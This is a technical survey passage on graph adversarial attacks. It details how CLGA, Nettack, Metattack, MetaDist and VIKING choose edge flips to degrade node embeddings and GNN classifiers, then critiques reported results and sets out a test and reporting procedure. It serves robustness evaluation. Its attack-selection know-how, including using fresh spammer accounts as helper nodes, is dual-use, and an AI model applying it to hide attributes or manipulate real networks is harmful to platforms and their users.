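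Newer embedding methods often use contrastive learning. The algorithm makes two randomly altered copies of the graph, for example by dropping edges and hiding features, and computes a vector for every node in each copy. Training pulls the two vectors of the same node together and pushes the vectors of different nodes apart. *Unsupervised Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Loss Back-propagation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduces CLGA, an attack that uses gradients to find edge edits that should increase this training loss. CLGA computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the edges of both copies, then adds missing edges with large positive gradients and removes existing edges with large negative ones.

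CLGA needs features and a differentiable model such as a GCN, but no labels. On three datasets it did more damage than earlier label-free attacks, including the spectral attack, and about as much as some attacks that use labels. Its edits also harmed DeepWalk. According to *EdgePruner* (2023), the spectral attack is weak against a recent contrastive model because the attack relies only on random walks. CLGA is therefore a more relevant label-free test than the spectral attack for a contrastive pipeline.

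### Gradient attacks on graph convolutional networks

Attacks on GCNs developed separately and usually rely on labels. The first was Nettack, introduced in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018). It targets one node and tries to maximise the log-probability of the most likely wrong class minus that of the original class. To make this tractable, the attacker replaces the GCN with a linear model by dropping the non-linear steps between layers. The effect of a single flip then has a closed form, and the attacker greedily picks the flips with the highest scores.

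Nettack distinguishes the target from the nodes that the attacker controls. In an influencer attack, the attacker edits only nodes other than the target, as a fraudster with a few hijacked accounts might. Zügner and colleagues also restrict the edits so that the degree distribution still looks natural. They fit a power law to the degrees before and after the edits, and use a likelihood ratio test to check that both could come from the same distribution. Nettack can change features as well as edges, but Ma and colleagues note that poisoning the edges has proved more effective.

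Metattack, the attack in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, lowers accuracy over the whole graph. It treats the adjacency matrix as a setting of the training process, like a learning rate, and asks how the final loss would change if an entry changed and the model were retrained. The attacker works in a loop:

1. Train a surrogate GCN on the current graph.
2. Compute the gradient of the attack loss through the training process, for every pair of nodes.
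3. Make the one flip that promises the largest increase in loss, and start again.

The attack loss needs labels, but usually only a small share of nodes have them. Metattack therefore first trains a model on the clean graph and uses its predictions as labels for the other nodes.

This loop is slow on large graphs because it computes a gradient for every pair. PR-BCD (projected randomized block coordinate descent), by Geisler and colleagues, works on a random sample of pairs instead. The attacker gives each sampled pair a flip weight between 0 and 1, improves the weights by gradient steps, scales them back to stay within the budget, and replaces the pairs whose weights stay near 0 with new random ones. Memory use depends on the size of the sample and the number of edges, not the number of possible pairs. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* credits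 PR-BCD with making gradient methods scale better through this sparse optimisation and a new surrogate loss.

Later work mostly improved the loss. Metattack uses cross-entropy, whose gradient for a node is proportional to 1 − q, where q is the probability that the surrogate assigns to the node's correct class. The gradient is largest for nodes that the surrogate already confidently misclassifies, so the attacker wastes edge flips on them. GraD, a 2023 attack, uses a loss whose gradient is proportional to q(1 − q). This peaks at q = 0.5, where a small change in q can still change the prediction.

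Peng and Xu (2026), in *Surrogate as Teacher*, take this further in an attack called MetaDist. It has two surrogate models. The "teacher" starts out trained on the clean graph and gives each unlabelled node a probability p for every class. The "student" trains on the edited graph and gives probabilities q. The attacker looks for the flip that most increases the disagreement between them, averaged over the unlabelled nodes:

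Σ q_c · log(q_c / p_c), summed over classes c.

This quantity, the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, also directs flips towards uncertain nodes, but its gradient in that range is much stronger than that of GraD's loss. After each round, the teacher takes one small training step using the student's gradient to keep its predictions current as the graph changes.

The table shows the accuracy of a GCN retrained after each attack, with a budget of 5% of the edges and labels for 10% of the nodes.

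| Attack | Cora | CiteSeer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 72.1 | 95.2 |
| Random flips | 81.8 | 71.7 | 91.7 |
| Metattack | 75.2 | 68.3 | 77.6 |
| GraD | 69.5 | 60.5 | 74.4 |
| MetaDist | 67.2 | 57.6 | 68.1 |

Most of the gain comes from the loss function. The attack lowered accuracy on Cora only to 75.0 with the ordinary Kullback–Leibler divergence, which swaps p and q, but to 68.4 with a fixed teacher. The attack transfers less well to a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour: its accuracy on Cora fell from 84.4 to 78.6. Peng and Xu did not attack DeepWalk or node2vec, so these results provide little evidence about embeddings trained without features.

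A weak gradient attack can also make a model look more robust than it is. In the same experiments, the PGD attack, which relaxes all edges to continuous weights and follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, slightly raised the GCN's accuracy on Cora, to 83.7%.

### Which attacks to run

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Main computation |
|---|---|---|
| VIKING | Graph, labels | Counting neighbours, then sorting |
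| Spectral, general | Graph | All eigenvectors, once |
| Spectral, targeted | Graph, labels | The same, plus matrix inverses |
| Sun and colleagues' attack | Graph, embedding method, pairs to attack | Repeated gradient steps |
| GF-Attack | Graph, features, type of model | Eigenvectors once, then scoring per target |
| STACK | Graph | Eigenvalue updates after each flip |
| CLGA | Graph, features | Gradients of a contrastive model |
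| Nettack | Graph, features, labels | Closed-form scores on a linear model |
| Metattack, MetaDist | Graph, features, some labels | Retraining a surrogate for each flip |
| PR-BCD | Graph, features, labels, a model to differentiate | Gradients on sampled pairs |

For a DeepWalk or node2vec pipeline, the general spectral attack is a natural choice to run alongside VIKING, with random edge additions as a baseline for both. For a GCN, MetaDist is the strongest of these attacks in the tests above, and a tester can train its surrogates on the attribute to be hidden instead of the usual class.

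Some of these methods are impractical on large graphs. The spectral surrogate sums over all the discarded components, so it needs every eigenvector. For a million nodes, that means storing 10¹² numbers, or 8 terabytes at double precision. Metattack and MetaDist retrain for every flip, so flipping 5% of Cora's edges takes about 400 rounds of retraining. Most of the evidence comes from networks of a few thousand nodes. The largest graph in Xu and colleagues' tests was a phone network with 34,210 nodes and 187,845 calling links.

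Several of these attacks lower label homophily without computing it. Most of the edges Metattack adds join nodes of different classes, a pattern that a theorem explains for simplified graph neural networks. *Quantifying the Noise* uses the same idea to score possible new edges around a target node. The score multiplies the weight that a GCN would give the new neighbour by how much the two nodes' predicted classes differ, so the highest-scoring edges join low-degree nodes whose predicted classes differ, much like the edges VIKING adds. The score assumes a homophilous graph.

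The pattern is less certain for the spectral attack, because Bojchevski and Günnemann compared the chosen edges by degree and centrality but not by label. Even edges added without regard to labels lower homophily when it starts high. With two equal classes and an edge homophily of 0.90, adding 10% more edges at random lowers it to 0.86. A tester can check whether an attack favors cross-class pairs by comparing the share of its added edges that join different labels with the share among all unlinked pairs.

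## Running the attack and measuring the damage

To measure the damage from a set of edge flips, a tester has to retrain the embedding on the edited graph and check what a classifier can still predict from the new vectors.

### A test procedure

1. Split the nodes into training, validation and test sets, and save the split. Ngo and colleagues use 10%, 10% and 80% of the nodes and draw five such splits.
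2. For link prediction, choose the pairs to rank before the attack. Bojchevski and Günnemann take 10% of the edges and three times as many non-edges, train without those edges, and forbid the attack from flipping any of the chosen pairs.
3. Tune the embedding and the probe on the clean graph with the validation nodes, then keep those settings.
4. Choose the flips. Run additions, removals and a mix as separate attacks, each at several budgets.
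5. Retrain the embedding on the edited graph, train a new probe for the attribute, and compare its score on the test nodes with that of always guessing the most common value.
6. Rank the held-out pairs by the similarity of their new vectors and compute average precision.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 on the unedited graph, after random flips, and after simple baselines such as random edges between nodes with different labels. Every baseline gets the same budget as the attack.
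8. Repeat everything over several splits and random seeds, and report means and standard deviations.

Step 5 requires a new probe because DeepWalk's loss depends only on dot products between vectors. Two runs on the same graph can therefore produce vectors that differ by a rotation, so a probe trained on one run may fail on the other. Retraining on the unedited graph in step 7 shows how much the score varies between seeds.

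Saving the splits matters because the choice of training nodes affects robustness. *Complex network effects on the robustness of graph convolutional networks* compares three ways of choosing them on Cora and CiteSeer, under an attack on the whole graph. All three models tested had higher accuracy after the attack when the training nodes were chosen with a scheme called GreedyCover.

The random baseline separates the effect of the attacker's choices from the effect of changing that many edges at all. *Pitfalls in Evaluating GNNs Under Label Poisoning Attacks*, which studies attacks that change training labels instead of edges, shows why this baseline is necessary. It finds settings in which the leading attacks do no better than random label flips.

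### VIKING on Cora

Gupta and Chakraborty tested VIKING on three real and two synthetic networks with five embedding methods: DeepWalk by factorisation (SVD), DeepWalk by skip-gram, node2vec, LINE and a two-layer GCN. After each attack they retrained the embedding, trained a classifier on 10% of the labels, and averaged micro F1 over ten runs. They allowed the attacker 1,000 edge flips on every network except the smallest, where the limit was 500.

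The table shows their results on Cora. Each cell gives the scores for additions, removals and mixed flips, in that order.

| Embedding | Clean | Random flips | Spectral attack | VIKING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk, SVD | 0.82 / 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.76 / 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.81 / 0.76 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 0.77 / 0.72 |
| DeepWalk, skip-gram | 0.81 / 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.74 / 0.80 / 0.76 | 0.79 / 0.73 / 0.72 | 0.68 / 0.75 / 0.68 |
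| node2vec | 0.77 / 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.70 / 0.77 / 0.71 | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.65 / 0.71 / 0.58 |
| LINE | 0.76 / 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.69 / 0.71 / 0.72 | 0.73 / 0.62 / 0.61 | 0.67 / 0.69 / 0.68 |
| GCN | 0.79 / 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.76 / 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.77 / 0.75 / 0.74 | 0.73 / 0.74 / 0.72 |

The largest drop is for node2vec, where VIKING's mixed flips lower the score from 0.76 to 0.58, compared with 0.67 for the spectral attack's mixed flips. The 0.58 looks like an outlier. For the other four embeddings, VIKING's mixed flips and its additions give scores within 0.01 of each other, as expected if the ranking mostly picks additions. For node2vec, the gap is 0.07 on Cora but at most 0.02 on each of the other four networks. If additions alone are a better guide, VIKING lowers node2vec's score to 0.65, only slightly below the spectral attack's 0.67.

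With removals alone, the spectral attack does more damage than VIKING to every embedding except the GCN, and with mixed flips it also does more damage to LINE. But its additions do less damage than random additions in all five rows. This may partly explain why Xu and colleagues found the spectral attack weaker than random flips, although their budget and victim models differed.

Adding random edges is a strong baseline on Cora. It causes at least half as much damage as VIKING for every embedding, and for LINE it causes seven points of damage compared with VIKING's nine. As on CiteSeer, most random pairs of nodes have different labels anyway.

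Gupta and Chakraborty report no standard deviations, but their scores on the clean graph give a rough idea of the noise. The clean graph is the same whichever kind of flip follows, yet node2vec's average on it ranges from 0.76 to 0.79 and LINE's from 0.73 to 0.76. Differences of two or three points between attacks therefore mean little. When edges are removed, the spectral attack has a clear lead only on LINE, where it is ahead by seven points.

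### The other four networks

The LFR network has 1,000 nodes, 11,000 edges and three communities, which serve as labels. The Forest Fire network has 1,000 nodes and 2,721 edges. Its generator produces no communities, so Gupta and Chakraborty found 30 with the Louvain algorithm, which groups nodes by their edges. Because these labels are derived from the clean edges, a classifier that predicts them is not recovering independent information about the nodes.

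The next table compares all five networks for SVD DeepWalk and mixed flips. The budget is a share of each network's undirected edges, of which CiteSeer has 3,668.

| Network | Budget | Clean | Random flips | Spectral attack | VIKING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 12.5% | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| PolBlogs | 6.0% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| CiteSeer | 27.3% | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
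| LFR | 9.1% | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Forest Fire | 18.4% | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

PolBlogs provides the best evidence for VIKING. Random flips leave the score unchanged to two decimals, while VIKING lowers it by 12 points with the smallest budget of the five. The network has two classes of similar size, so about half of all random additions join blogs on the same political side, and an attacker who knows the labels can avoid those additions.

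On CiteSeer, VIKING lowers the score by 20 points, and random flips with the same budget lower it by 14. On Forest Fire, VIKING lowers it by 19 and random flips by 16. Most of the damage therefore comes from the size of the budget, but a reader who saw only the clean and attacked scores would attribute it to VIKING's ranking.

VIKING also lowers the scores of the other embeddings, again with mixed flips:

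| Network | DeepWalk, skip-gram | node2vec | LINE | GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolBlogs | 0.95 to 0.81 | 0.95 to 0.84 | 0.93 to 0.90 | 0.96 to 0.90 |
| CiteSeer | 0.66 to 0.46 | 0.66 to 0.45 | 0.57 to 0.46 | 0.64 to 0.51 |
| Forest Fire | 0.67 to 0.54 | 0.49 to 0.37 | 0.66 to 0.56 | 0.82 to 0.58 |

On LFR, Gupta and Chakraborty report drops of 4 points for node2vec and 5 for LINE. They also varied the LFR parameter μ from 0.1 to 0.7. This parameter is normally the share of a node's edges that leave its community, though their text describes it as the share that stay inside. VIKING did more damage than the other attacks at every value of μ, but no attack did much at the extremes, presumably because the communities are too distinct to obscure within the budget at one end and already hard to recover at the other.

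None of these attacks hides the label. After the attack on PolBlogs, a classifier trained on 10% of the labels still identifies a blog's political side more than 80% of the time. Always guessing the larger side would be right slightly more than half the time.

The paper's abstract says that VIKING outperforms earlier attacks by up to 18%, a figure that should be read with care. On Cora, VIKING's largest lead over the spectral attack is 11 points. The 18-point difference there is node2vec's drop from its clean score, which is 24% in relative terms. Node2vec drops further on another real network, CiteSeer, where adding edges lowers its score from 0.66 to 0.44.

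### Counting the budget

On CiteSeer, 1,000 flips amount to about 27% of the edges, but Gupta and Chakraborty report 18.74%. Their doubled edge count of 7,388 doesn't explain the discrepancy, since it would give 13.5%.

The printed figure would be correct for 5,336 edges, which is one digit away from the 7,336 that Bojchevski and Günnemann list, so it may be a typing error. The paper also makes a smaller error for Cora, printing 12.25% where the division gives 12.53%. The same table counts each of Cora's 7,981 edges once but apparently counts CiteSeer's edges twice.

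The correction changes how the results compare. If all 1,000 flips on CiteSeer are removals, the average node goes from 3.5 neighbours to 2.5. Removing that many edges would probably make an embedding worse, regardless of how they were chosen.

With mixed flips, both versions of DeepWalk lost more on PolBlogs than on Cora. This contradicts Gupta and Chakraborty's claim that PolBlogs suffered least because the budget there was the smallest share of the edges. VIKING lowered SVD DeepWalk's score by about 2 points per 1% of edges on PolBlogs, and by 0.7 to 1.0 points on the other four networks.

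These rates are only a rough guide, because damage doesn't grow in proportion to the budget. When Bojchevski and Günnemann removed 250 edges from CiteSeer, SVD DeepWalk's F1 fell by 7.59%, and removing 500 lowered it by 9.68%. A tester should compare attacks that change the same share of edges and, if possible, plot the damage at several budgets.

Mixing up dataset versions can cause further errors. Ngo and colleagues list CiteSeer with 3,327 nodes and 3,668 edges, which appears to combine the node count of the larger version with the edge count of the 2,110-node version. It is safest to count the nodes and edges in the loaded graph.

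### Link prediction sometimes improved

For link prediction, Gupta and Chakraborty report results only for edge removals, which they say had the most effect. The table shows average precision on the clean graph and after the VIKING attack.

| Network | DeepWalk, SVD | DeepWalk, skip-gram | node2vec | LINE | GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.95 to 0.89 | 0.95 to 0.91 | 0.95 to 0.90 | 0.95 to 0.90 | 0.59 to 0.49 |
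| PolBlogs | 0.77 to 0.76 | 0.46 to 0.45 | 0.37 to 0.33 | 0.63 to 0.63 | 0.35 to 0.36 |
| CiteSeer | 0.88 to 0.74 | 0.95 to 0.81 | 0.92 to 0.76 | 0.95 to 0.79 | 0.40 to 0.08 |
| Forest Fire | 0.69 to 0.57 | 0.76 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 0.45 | 0.70 to 0.54 | 0.55 to 0.13 |

On Cora, random removals do almost as well as VIKING. They bring the scores of the four embeddings other than the GCN to between 0.90 and 0.92, within 0.01 of VIKING's results. The GCN is a poor test of link prediction anyway, because it trains on labels rather than links.

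Some scores rose after the attacks. On LFR, every attack improved skip-gram DeepWalk's average precision, by between 1% and 13%, with the smallest gains under the two versions of VIKING. On PolBlogs, random removals raised node2vec's score from 0.37 to 0.41 and the GCN's from 0.35 to 0.39.

Gupta and Chakraborty suggest that the LFR graph is sparse, and that the flips leave shapes that are easier to tell apart, such as a path where there was a triangle. But the average node in their LFR network has 22 neighbours, against fewer than four in CiteSeer, where link prediction got much worse. Alternatively, cosine similarity may separate edges from non-edges badly in a dense community, where most unlinked pairs also share many neighbours, so removing some edges could help or hurt. Skip-gram did score low on LFR before the attack, below 0.38.

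The paper doesn't state how many non-edges the test set has per edge, which makes the scores hard to interpret. With r non-edges per edge, the worst possible ranking has an average precision of about 1 − r·ln(1 + 1/r). This is 0.14 for r = 3, the ratio in the spectral attack's tests. The GCN's score on CiteSeer is 0.08, which is below that minimum, so the test set must have at least five non-edges per edge.

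### Which labels the attacker used

The full version of VIKING uses node labels, including the 90% that the classifier later has to predict. This is a legitimate worst case, such as an insider who knows every true label, but it does not show what an outsider could do. It also makes the comparison with the spectral attack uneven, because the general form of that attack uses no labels. Randomly adding edges between nodes with different labels is a fairer baseline.

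The semi-supervised version, which starts from 10% of the labels, is more realistic. A tester who runs it should keep the attacker's known labels separate from the test labels, and state whether they overlap with the operator's training labels.

### A benchmark of targeted attacks

Ngo and colleagues ran the largest of these evaluations, with 453,461 training runs. About 78% of those runs were used to choose hyperparameters, and 98,960 were used to evaluate attacks. The benchmark covers targeted attacks on graph neural networks but does not test VIKING, DeepWalk or node2vec, so its results are more useful for planning an evaluation than for judging how well those embeddings resist edits.

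The protocol has five random splits and three runs per split. On each split, the benchmark tunes both the victim model and the attacker's surrogate on clean data. It then picks 50 target nodes that the victim classifies correctly:

- 10 with the highest degree and 10 with the lowest;
- 10 with the highest margin and 10 with the lowest;
- 10 at random.

The attacker gets one to five edits per target. After each attack, the benchmark checks the trained victim's prediction on the edited graph (evasion), retrains the victim and checks again (poisoning), and restores the clean graph. The score is the share of targets that the victim misclassifies. The printed pseudocode counts a success when the prediction is still correct, so reimplementations should follow the prose instead.

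The table gives misclassification rates, in percent, for an undefended GCN after poisoning with one edge flip per target. FGA follows the gradient of a surrogate's loss, SGA searches only a small subgraph around the target, and GOttack limits its search to nodes in certain structural positions. L¹D-RND is a deliberately naive baseline that trains no surrogate. It uses degree and features to choose nodes and changes edges attached to them.

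| Attack | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| L¹D-RND | 15.5 | 16.3 | 9.7 |
| FGA | 30.0 | 31.9 | 35.3 |
| Nettack | 33.5 | 36.4 | 34.1 |
| PGD | 31.7 | 30.8 | 33.6 |
| PR-BCD | 32.8 | 34.3 | 29.6 |
| SGA | 29.3 | 25.2 | 34.1 |
| GOttack | 33.3 | 34.3 | 35.6 |

The standard deviations are about 3 to 8 points, so many of the gaps between the optimised attacks are within the noise. The rates also describe only the 50 chosen target nodes. Twenty of these have the lowest degrees or margins, which makes them easy to attack, so the average over all nodes could be quite different.

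The naive baseline looks weak in this table but does much better in other experiments. Across three homophilous datasets and three defended models, it had the highest misclassification rate in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. On two heterophilous datasets without defences, its average rank among the seven attacks was 2.33, compared with 5.48 for Nettack. Attacking 50 targets on Cora with one flip each took 0.17 seconds with the baseline, 20 seconds with Nettack and 159 seconds with PR-BCD. An attack that cannot beat this baseline on the model under test is unlikely to be a hard test of that model.

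The choice of target nodes considerably affects the results. Many earlier studies follow Nettack's selection of 10 high-margin, 10 low-margin and 20 random nodes, which can leave out most high-degree nodes. In the benchmark's poisoning tests on homophilous graphs, the average misclassification rate for high-degree nodes was only 5% to 28%, even without a defence. With one edge flip on PubMed, choosing high-degree targets lowered a GCN's average misclassification rate by 22.59%.

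This matters for VIKING too, because θ favours flips at low-degree nodes. Micro F1 counts every node equally, and most nodes in a citation network have few neighbours. A tester should therefore report the probe's accuracy for each degree group as well as overall. An operator whose important accounts have thousands of contacts would learn little from the overall figure if accounts with only a few contacts dominate it.

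Tuning the victim model can make it more or less vulnerable. Ngo and colleagues found that tuned models were generally more vulnerable than fixed ones on Cora and CiteSeer. For SGA against GIN, a graph neural network that sums neighbours' vectors, the poisoning rates differed by 15.27% on average. On PubMed, tuning made GraphSAGE, another common graph neural network, harder to attack. An evaluation with default settings can therefore understate or overstate a pipeline's robustness.

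Graph size is another constraint. On a citation network of 169,343 papers, only three of the seven attacks finished within the 120-hour limit, and FGA needed more than 100 gigabytes of memory. The benchmark therefore has no results for the other four attacks on graphs of that size.

### What a report of an attack must state

- The dataset version, with the number of nodes and undirected edges counted in the loaded graph.
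- The budget as a number of flips and as a share of undirected edges, with additions and removals listed separately, and the largest number of flips at any one node.
- Whether the attack is poisoning or evasion, and targeted or untargeted. For a targeted attack, how the tester chose the targets, and their degrees.
- What the attacker knew: the graph, the features, the embedding method, and which labels, including any overlap with the test set.
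- The implementation. The class named VikingAttack in roksana, for instance, does not implement VIKING.
- The embedding's settings, such as the dimension, window size and node2vec's p and q, and how the tester chose them.
- The splits, the number of seeds, and standard deviations.
- Scores on the clean graph, after random flips and after at least one simple baseline with the same budget, along with the score from always guessing the most common value.
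- For link prediction, the number of non-edges per edge, and whether the attacker could edit the test pairs.
- Results by node degree, and whether each reported drop is in points or in percent of the clean score.
- Whether the attacker knew about any defence and designed the attack around it.

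## Judging which graphs and nodes are vulnerable

Mixing the attribute values among a node's neighbours harms a model only if the model relies on those neighbours to predict the attribute. The harm from one edge flip depends on how homophilous the graph is, how many neighbours the edge's two nodes have, and what the node's own features reveal about the attribute.

### One flip on a homophilous graph

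In *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2022) calculate what a single flip does to a simplified GCN. Their theorems rest on these assumptions:

- Every node has a share h of its neighbours in its own class, and the rest spread evenly over the other c − 1 classes.
- A node's features are a noisy version of its class.
- The model averages over each node and its neighbours twice, then applies one linear map. It has no ReLU step.
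- The model fits the clean graph perfectly, and the attacker makes one flip afterwards, so this is an evasion attack.
- The flip joins or separates a target node and a helper node that the model classifies correctly.
- The flip does not change the weights of the target's other neighbours. This is a mild simplification for a node with 20 neighbours and a crude one for a node with a single neighbour.

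The attacker wants to lower the target's margin, the lead of its true class over the strongest other class. If homophily h is at least 1/c, the level expected when edges are placed at random among c equal-sized classes, only edge flips that lower homophily reduce the margin. Flipping the target's own edges reduces it more than flipping edges one step further away.

Zhu and colleagues point out that not every flip that lowers homophily is effective. A cross-class edge may reduce a large margin without changing the prediction, and a retrained model can learn a regular pattern of cross-class edges. Their experiments also show that it can matter a great deal when an attack happens. A GCN's accuracy on Cora fell from 83% to 32% when Metattack changed 20% of the edges before training, but most models lost less than 2% when the same kind of attack came after training.

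The proof also gives the size of the effect. If every node has degree d, one cross-class edge lowers a margin of 1 by

(a + 1/(d+1)) / ((d+1)·a²), where a = (d(ch − 1) + c − 1) / ((d+1)(c − 1)).

Here a is the amount by which a node's own class exceeds each other class in the average over the node and its neighbours. The table uses seven classes, as in Cora.

| Degree | Margin lost at h = 0.8 | Margin lost at h = 0.4 |
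|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

The prediction changes once the loss exceeds 1. At h = 0.4, editing one edge is enough to change the prediction for a node with two neighbours, although this figure is only approximate for nodes with so few neighbours. A graph with partly mixed neighbourhoods is therefore easier to attack than a strongly homophilous one, as long as the model still uses information from its edges.

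### When a same-class edge does the harm

Below h = 1/c, the direction can reverse, so that joining two nodes of the same class reduces the target's margin. The new edge adds the helper's own features to the target's first average, which favours the helper's class. It also adds the helper's averaged vector to the second average, and if the helper has many neighbours in other classes, that vector points away from the helper's class. The margin falls when this second effect is larger than the first.

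For a target of degree d_t and a helper of degree d_u, this requires d_t > c − 2 and

d_u ≥ (d_t + 2)(c − 1) / (d_t − c + 2).

With five classes and a target of degree 10, the threshold is 12 · 4 / 7, or about 6.9, so the helper needs at least seven neighbours. If none of the seven shares its class, the helper's class makes up 1/8 of its average and each other class makes up 7/32, a deficit of 0.094. The helper's own features contribute 1/11, or 0.091, to the target's first average, slightly less than the deficit. With six neighbours the deficit is 0.071, so a cross-class edge is still the harmful one.

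Homophily also has to be low enough:

h < [d_u(d_t − c + 2) − (d_t + 2)(c − 1)] / [(d_t + 1)·c·d_u].

In the same example, a helper of degree 7 works only if h is below 0.003, and a helper of degree 20 only if h is below 0.084. When h is above 0.127, no helper reverses the direction. If either node has few neighbours, the attacker should still add cross-class edges on a strongly heterophilous graph.

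With only two classes, a reversal can occur over a much wider range of h. If both nodes have degree 10, same-class edges do the harm whenever h is below 0.40. VIKING always chooses flips to lower θ, so its flips may help a trained GCN on a dense two-class graph where most edges join different classes. A tester with such a graph, which could be a fraud network, should also run VIKING with the sign reversed.

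### The test with Nettack

Zhu and colleagues checked the theorems on three citation networks, a Facebook friendship network with two classes (FB100), and a sample of a patent citation network with five classes (Snap). For each graph, they drew 60 random targets three times and used Nettack to make one flip per target. The table covers the effective flips against targets that a GCN had classified correctly. The last two columns give the share of these flips that raised heterophily, measured first by true labels and then by the GCN's predicted labels.

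| Dataset | h | Effective flips | Additions | True labels | Predicted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.804 | 150 | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| PubMed | 0.802 | 153 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CiteSeer | 0.736 | 121 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| FB100 | 0.531 | 112 | 100% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Snap | 0.134 | 51 | 100% | 64.7% | 100% |

The two label columns differ because a GCN classifies only about 54% of test nodes correctly on FB100 and 27% on Snap. When Nettack used a helper that the GCN had misclassified, it sometimes joined two nodes with the same true class but different predicted classes. When a model's accuracy is low, an attacker who knows its predictions may therefore choose better flips than one who knows only the true labels.

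The 100% figures are weaker evidence for the theorems than they appear, because Nettack uses a linear surrogate much like the model in the proofs to find flips that push the target towards another class. The 150 effective flips on Cora also roughly match the number of targets that a GCN classifies correctly there, so "effective" probably means that the flip reduced the margin, whether or not the prediction changed.

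The test also did not examine the reversal, because almost all helpers on FB100 and Snap had degree 1 or 2, and none had a degree above 5. An attack that used high-degree helpers on a strongly heterophilous graph would better test that part of the theory.

### Why low-degree nodes are easier to change

Low-degree nodes are easy targets because a new neighbour makes up a large part of a small neighbourhood. They are also effective helpers because their averaged vectors still consist largely of their own features, which gives a clear signal for their class. A GCN's degree weighting strengthens this signal, giving a helper with two edges almost six times the weight of a helper with 100. Accounts that spammers have just opened are therefore suitable helpers from the start.

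A robustness figure can look good because the test left out nodes with few neighbours. Ma and colleagues ran their targeted attacks only on nodes with more than ten neighbours and made at most five flips per target, less than half of each neighbourhood. Their results are useful for comparing models on well-connected nodes but probably understate the damage to a typical node in a citation network.

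### Features that make edges less important

Edge flips cannot change a node's own features, so they do less damage to a model that can predict the attribute from features alone. On CiteSeer, a neural network that ignores edges correctly classified 71% of the targets in Zhu and colleagues' main experiments. A GCN, which also uses edges, reached 73% on the clean graph but only 21% after Nettack poisoned the graph with as many flips per target as the target had neighbours.

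Language models can turn a node's text into more informative features. Ma and colleagues used Metattack to change 20% of PubMed's edges, then trained GCNs on the edited graph with different encodings of the papers' text. In the table, "same-label share" is the share of a paper's nearest neighbours in feature space that have its label, and the drop is the loss in accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the unedited graph. TAPE encodes explanations written by GPT-3.5 alongside the original text.

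| Text features | Same-label share | Accuracy after attack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies (TF-IDF) | 75.7% | 74.1% | 14.0% |
| LLaMA-2 | 76.2% | 73.1% | 16.9% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 82.3% | 76.5% | 13.8% |
| TAPE | 91.8% | 84.9% | 8.8% |
| ModernBERT | 93.1% | 83.6% | 7.5% |
| E5-Large | 93.4% | 84.7% | 9.0% |

How well the features separate the classes seems to matter more than the size of the language model. LLaMA-2 has 7 billion parameters, but its features separate PubMed's classes barely better than word frequencies do, and they lost more accuracy. E5-Large has only 300 million parameters and did far better.

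The gains are not uniform. With a graph attention network on a set of computer science papers from 2023 or later, five of the eight language-model encodings lost a larger share of their accuracy than word vectors did. Ma and colleagues also appear to have reused one set of edits for all encodings, so the attacker did not optimise against the stronger ones.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on Graphs with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, gave the attacker full knowledge of each model and its features. With 25% of Cora's edges changed at prediction time, a GCN lost 22.7% of its accuracy with simple word features, 12.0% with features from the language model Sentence-BERT and 10.4% with LLaMA features. Language-model features therefore keep their advantage under an attack aimed at them, but they do not make a model safe. With the same share of edges changed on the larger Arxiv citation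 network, accuracy fell by 44% even with fine-tuned LLaMA features, compared with 63% with simple word features.

*Rethinking Message Passing as Retrieval for Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (2026) introduces a model that depends less on the given edges because it retrieves relevant context instead of relying only on a node's immediate neighbourhood. Under SGA, the model kept an accuracy of 57% to 85% on four datasets, while the accuracy of ordinary GCNs and graph attention networks fell sharply. SGA was not designed to target retrieval, so an attack on the retrieval step itself would be a harder test.

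A model that relies on text can also be attacked through that text, because spammers write their own profiles. *TrustGLM* (2025), a study of language models adapted to graphs, found that models relying more on text tended to suffer more from text attacks, and models relying more on structure suffered more from edge attacks. Ma and colleagues saw a similar effect when they combined Metattack with rewritten training texts on PubMed. The rewriting lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 77.1% with E5-Large, but only from 74.1% to 73.4% with word frequencies. *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (Lei, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tests text edits, edge edits and combinations of the two on ten datasets. A pipeline that uses text needs the same range of tests.

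DeepWalk and node2vec use no node features, so informative text on the nodes does not protect them from these attacks. An attacker may hide an attribute from those embeddings and still fail to hide it from a GCN that uses the text.

### When edits change the right answer

Suppose a node has three neighbours in its own class and one in another, and an attacker connects it to three more nodes in the other class. The node now has four neighbours in the other class and three in its own. A model that switches its prediction correctly reflects the edited graph, but a standard robustness test counts the switch as a failure.

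In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) separate such cases by comparing a model with a reference classifier that makes the same prediction on the clean graph. An edit is adversarial if it changes the model's prediction but not the reference's. If it changes only the reference's prediction, the model is *over-robust*, meaning that it fails to respond to a real change in the evidence.

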